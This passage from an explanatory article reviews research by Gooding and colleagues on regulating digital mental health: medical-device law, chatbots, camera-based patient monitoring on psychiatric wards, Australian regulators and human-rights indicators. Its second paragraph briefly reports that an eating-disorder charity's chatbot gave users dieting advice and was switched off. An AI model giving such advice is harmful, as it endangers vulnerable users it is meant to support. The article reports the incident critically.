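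The write-up is most useful on medical device law. Under the EU's earlier rules, most manufacturers put their mental health apps in the lowest risk class and assessed the evidence themselves. Newer rules, meant to raise standards, appear to move practically all such apps into a higher class, with a longer and more expensive process. But the law applies only if the manufacturer states a medical purpose, so a company can avoid providing any clinical evidence by calling its product a "wellness" app. The newer rules may therefore leave more apps untested, though the write-up gives no figures on how many companies have avoided them this way. The participants suggested lighter requirements for some products.

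Gooding discussed chatbots on the eMHPrac podcast later that year. He described reports that an American eating disorder charity had dismissed its staff and introduced a chatbot, then switched it off almost immediately because it gave users dieting advice. He also criticised Koko, an online support service that had tested a language model on about 4,000 people. Users had received some notice, but he thought they had not understood it well enough to give informed consent.

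Gooding's early work on the subject stressed that technology creates situations without legal precedent. By then, however, he thought it "a bit of a myth" that technology outpaces law, and one that suits technologists who would rather not hire a lawyer. His example was BetterHelp, an online therapy company that promised to keep users' data private and then shared it with Facebook and others. The US Federal Trade Commission fined it $7.8 million under old rules against deceptive conduct. The example supports his argument well because BetterHelp had broken an explicit promise. It is less clear how such rules would apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without having promised anything, and Gooding accepted that some new laws would be necessary.

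He was more positive about Australia, where public money pays for many digital services. He praised its national standards for these services as the most consultative he had seen, but left open whether a voluntary scheme would be enough.

### The case for wider access

Advocates of digital psychiatry begin their case with the people who get no care. A commission of the World Psychiatric Association and *The Lancet Psychiatry* suggested in 2017 that digital tools could help reach "billions of people". Noble, Ha and Greenshaw (2026), in *Mental health in the age of artificial intelligence*, write that AI could expand access, personalise treatment and relieve strained services. There is some evidence that digital tools expand access. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes a paper that found that apps, chatbots and similar tools had increased access to some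 kind of responsive care, particularly when the pandemic stopped face-to-face appointments. The early data on benefits were encouraging, but researchers needed to share more information about adverse events.

This argument is serious, and listing data breaches does not refute it. For someone who cannot afford a therapist or lives hours from one, the alternative to an imperfect app may be no treatment at all. Untreated distress also causes harm, though nobody records it as a technology failure. Gooding largely accepts the point for online therapy, which he called extremely beneficial. He objects that a tool's reach is little evidence that it works. *Digital Futures in Mind* cites a large 2018 survey that concluded that evidence of effectiveness in real-world settings was still inadequate.

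The access argument is strongest for therapy and self-help that people choose for themselves. It is weaker for software that detects illness, the largest group in the 2021 review, because detection does not provide care. In a service with a long waiting list, it may make the list longer. Fear of surveillance may also reduce access. Service users at the 2023 workshop warned that people who expect their data to be shared may avoid mental health services altogether, and some of them will be people the technology was supposed to reach.

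## Research at La Trobe on patient monitoring, regulation and human rights

Many patients on psychiatric wards cannot legally leave, which makes surveillance hard to avoid. Staff already check on patients through the night, and some British hospitals now use cameras and software to do part of this. Gooding calls this video-algorithmic patient monitoring (VAPM). He and Clifford first discussed the relevant law in *Semi-automated care* (2021), which tentatively questioned whether such monitoring would be lawful on psychiatric wards in some parts of Australia, particularly if it involved video.

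*Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (Gooding, Kennedy et al., July 2026) reported what patients, nurses, managers and vendors thought of such monitoring. Gooding and Kennedy wrote it with Simon D'Alfonso, Timothy Kariotis, Catherine Daniel and Bridget Hamilton.

The system uses a camera or other sensor in the patient's bedroom, and software estimates breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest. It can also estimate pulse by photoplethysmography, which uses light to detect the small changes in blood volume under the skin with each heartbeat. Unlike an ordinary pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger, the system doesn't touch the patient. Nurses see the results on a screen and can receive alerts. Developers are also trying to use these signals to warn staff of self-harm, assault or suicide, which is much harder than counting breaths because pulse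 is a poor guide to a person's intentions.

### The workshop

The researchers held one three-hour online workshop in December 2021, when Gooding was still at the University of Melbourne. The 16 participants were three consumers, seven nurses or nurse academics, two managers of acute mental health services, two people from a company that sells patient monitoring technology, a legal academic and a public health academic. After a summary of the existing research, the participants talked in small groups that mixed the roles. Four of the researchers then coded the transcripts by hand and sorted the codes into themes.

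The managers were concerned mainly with safety. One said that some patients die during the night, from suicide or from medical problems such as respiratory depression, and that this made him deeply uncomfortable as a clinician. He pointed out that staff in general intensive care take electronic monitoring for granted, while psychiatric intensive care has never had it. A nurse thought women in particular would find it reassuring that the system could detect someone entering another patient's bedroom.

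One consumer expected to feel less safe and said she would try to smash the device with a chair. She also said that monitoring the bedroom would only move self-harm elsewhere. A nurse and a vendor worried that trust in the system would make staff complacent. Two participants thought monitoring could retraumatise people whose abusers had used surveillance against them. Gooding and colleagues add that more than 70 per cent of people with a first episode of psychosis may have some form of persecutory delusion. In an English study of monitoring in seclusion rooms, some patients feared that the device could control them or emit "damaging rays".

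Better sleep was the most widely recognised benefit of VAPM. On night rounds, staff may shine a torch on patients and wake them. One nurse academic called these checks "terrible" and thought some patients might prefer a sensor. A consumer said that an end to the torchlight sounded "amazing", but asked, "can't we just stop doing it anyway?" Another participant, who had trained as a nurse, had learned to point the torch at the ceiling, which gives enough light to check on a patient without disturbing them. This weakens the case for using VAPM to improve sleep, because hospitals could fix much of the problem for free, although changing how staff use torches would not help a patient who stops breathing between checks.

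Participants worried about patients' privacy. A bedroom sensor could pick up someone masturbating, and staff might misinterpret what they saw. A manager suggested showing staff only a pixelated body shape, which would hide some detail, but patients might still feel constantly watched. Participants also asked whether the data would stay on a person's medical record and affect their treatment years later, whether a court could subpoena it, and whether managers would use it to judge nurses' performance.

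Gooding and colleagues examine these concerns through the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. Whether it does depends on who sends and receives the information, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions on which it passes. A nurse who looks through a bedroom door at night briefly checks whether the patient is asleep and breathing, and a patient who is awake can tell that someone has looked. With VAPM, the observation can be continuous, a technology company may handle the data, and the patient gets no warning. The researchers suggest narrowing this gap by telling patients when monitoring is on, limiting it to the hours when they are asleep, and giving them a screen that displays their own data.

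On consent, a vendor asked why the software should need a patient's permission when night checks do not. A nurse academic replied that a glance through the door does not automatically record physiological data, and that such recording would require consent elsewhere in medicine if the patient had the capacity to give it. The nurse academic favoured letting patients choose, but one consumer doubted that staff would switch the system off for someone who declined, and others expected short-staffed wards to leave it on by default. Gooding and colleagues conclude that consent is "at best, a partial safeguard" in this setting. Even a patient able to decide may find it hard to refuse people who also have power over leave and discharge.

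Views on staffing did not split clearly by group. One nurse academic said that much of the current work was not really about caring for patients, and that automating it could free nurses to support them, but also warned that hospitals might use the technology as an excuse to employ fewer nurses. The same equipment could lead to either outcome, depending on how a hospital uses the time it saves.

Some participants refused to weigh privacy against safety because they saw privacy, dignity and trust as conditions of good care. One consumer said that no electronic monitoring could detect that her hope "was just crushed", and that staff could find this out only by talking and listening to her. Evidence that VAPM saved lives would address doubts about whether it works, but not this objection. The objection is strongest where a hospital would monitor people against their will, and less persuasive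 for a patient who would choose a sensor over being woken, if the ward could offer a free choice.

The study cannot show how common any of these views are. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks. All seven consumers they invited were interested, but only three could attend, and all three had advocacy experience. Nurses may have held back in front of managers. The paper also labels two participants as nurses in some places and consumers in others, so some remarks are hard to attribute to either group.

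None of the participants had encountered VAPM in mental health care. The researchers knew of no Australian psychiatric ward that had trialled it, although one manager's service was planning a pilot. Participants therefore had no particular system to assess, and they may have disagreed partly because they imagined different ones. More than four years passed before publication, and in that time more British hospitals adopted the technology and opposition to it became more organised.

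### The British evidence

Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, reviewed 32 studies of surveillance in psychiatric hospitals, including CCTV and body-worn cameras. Nine, all British, covered VAPM. Gooding and colleagues note that eight of these were of low quality and had conflicts of interest. The exception, an evaluation at a high-security hospital, was based on interviews, so it was not designed to measure whether the technology prevents harm.

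Across the 32 studies, Griffiths and colleagues found conflicts of interest in which technology companies had funded the research, helped to carry it out or employed some of the authors. In one early study on a men's ward in England, researchers tested whether nurses could safely make observations from their office. They reported the number of staff and relatives who took part, but not the number of patients.

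A later paper reported that self-harm had fallen on wards in five NHS trusts after they introduced the monitoring. The journal has since retracted it because of an undeclared conflict of interest, not because of any established error in the data. Hospitals deciding whether to buy the system have very little independent research to rely on, and Griffiths and colleagues found insufficient evidence that surveillance technologies in general make wards safer or cheaper.

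British patients and campaigners have also objected to VAPM on rights grounds. At least one NHS trust reportedly stopped using it after complaints. The charity Rethink Mental Illness argues that hospitals should treat it as a "restrictive practice", a category that normally includes restraint and seclusion.

Gooding and colleagues recommend conditions on the use of VAPM rather than a ban. A hospital should first decide, with patients and staff, whether VAPM is appropriate at all, and only then plan how to introduce it. It should specify what the sensors record, who can see the data and which dignity and privacy requirements are not negotiable. If patients cannot realistically refuse, the hospital should need a stronger justification. The researchers also want independent, published evaluation before any wider use, citing a news report of a camera trial in Australian aged care that generated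 12,000 false alerts.

### Who regulates digital mental health services

In *Regulating digital mental health services in Australia*, Gooding and Pink (2026) mapped the regulators that might act when a digital service poses one of the "significant risks" described in Australia's national standards, such as threats to privacy, safety or data security. On average, about three regulators were relevant to each area of risk, though some areas had more than twice as many.

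Suppose, for example, that an online therapy service passes a psychologist's notes about clients to an advertiser. A client could complain to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner under the Privacy Act. If the psychologist was involved, the leak could also be a matter for the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency. *Developing policy and regulation for the safer use of artificial intelligence technologies* lists the agency among the bodies whose standards guide clinicians using AI. If the company had promised confidentiality, the consumer regulator might treat the leak as misleading conduct, much as the US Federal Trade Commission did with BetterHelp.

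Two other bodies might have a role. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care wrote the national standards, and a serious leak could put the service's accreditation in doubt, though the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) says accreditation is usually voluntary. The TGA regulates medicines and medical devices, so it would have a role only if the software counted as a medical device and the leak revealed a fault in it.

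The client is unlikely to know where to start, because that depends on facts inside the company, such as who released the notes and why. Having several regulators can make sense, since privacy law and device safety need different expertise, but it becomes a problem when each can reasonably send the complainant to another. Gooding and Pink recommend strengthening oversight and clarifying how people can complain.

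The TGA currently excludes some mental health software from its device rules and is reviewing whether this is still appropriate. It has surveyed suppliers (*Digital Mental Health Tools Regulatory Environment Survey*, 2025) and asked accredited services about the tools they use (*Digital mental health tools*).

A third survey, the TGA's *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey* (2026), drew 121 responses, 42 from consumers and the rest from professional users. Most consumers (78 per cent) wanted tools checked or approved before release, and only six thought they shared responsibility for judging whether a tool was safe. Sixteen professionals, or 22 per cent, reported seeing or experiencing an adverse event. Respondents chose to take part, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often such events happen. In June 2026 the TGA had not announced any change to the exclusions, and said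 its findings might inform a later public consultation.

In La Trobe University's *Regulating digital mental healthcare*, Gooding said that technology can provide high-quality care "safely and effectively", but that some services operate without a clear sense of their legal obligations. He suggested that developers may be uncertain about the law, that the law may not have caught up, or that a service may be breaking it. He gave more weight to gaps in the law here than he did on the 2023 podcast. He was discussing digital care in general and did not single out AI chatbots.

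### Lived experience and human rights standards

To address these problems, Gooding and colleagues argued in a 2025 article that people with lived experience should lead the governance of digital mental health technologies and collaborate in developing them. The article shares its main title with the *Digital Futures in Mind* report. K. Gilbert was the first of its seven authors, who also included Simon Katterl. They wrote that technology could either strengthen the most humane and communal parts of care or increase surveillance and extract data and wealth from people seeking help.

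The article is a commentary, so it does not test whether services led in this way are safer. The VAPM workshop offers a small example of what consumers can contribute. A discussion about how to replace the torch checks changed when a consumer asked why staff needed to do the checks that way at all. Australia's national standards already call for services to work with users from planning through to evaluation. But a company that does not need accreditation can avoid this requirement by not applying.

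Edinburgh Napier University's *A Human Rights Implementation Assessment for Mental Health Law and Policy* describes a project that Gooding leads with Neeraj Gill of Griffith University and Chris Maylea of La Trobe. They aim to design a tool for assessing how well mental health law, policy and practice carry out the CRPD. Mental health service users will help develop the tool, and the researchers plan to test it in two jurisdictions. The Australian Research Council is funding the project from January 2025 to December 2027, with up to $456,929 according to the grants database CivicGraph (2026).

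Such a tool needs indicators, which are measurable signs of whether a government is meeting an obligation. Gooding's University of Melbourne profile page lists a 2026 scoping review on the subject, *A human rights indicator for the mental health context*. For example, an assessor interested in access to advocates could check whether the law gives detained patients a right to one, what share of patients see one, and whether those who do are less likely to receive forced treatment. A state might do well on the first measure and badly on the other two, which would expose the gap between law and practice that Gooding criticised in his 2017 book.

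A badly chosen indicator could hide the gap instead. When Dutch hospitals reduced seclusion, involuntary medication rose, so a tool that counted only seclusion would have recorded an improvement. Measuring more things would help but would take staff time. Some clinicians already complain that stronger rights protections create paperwork that takes them away from patients. Maylea, Gooding and Edan considered this concern in *Literature Review*, written for the Mental Health Commission of Western Australia.

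A more basic difficulty is that the UN committees disagree. The CRPD committee would accept only a state with no forced treatment, whereas the Human Rights Committee would tolerate some detention. The researchers could publish the rates without setting a threshold for compliance, and both sides could use the figures. But a government could not then use the tool to determine whether its use of compulsory treatment complies with the convention.
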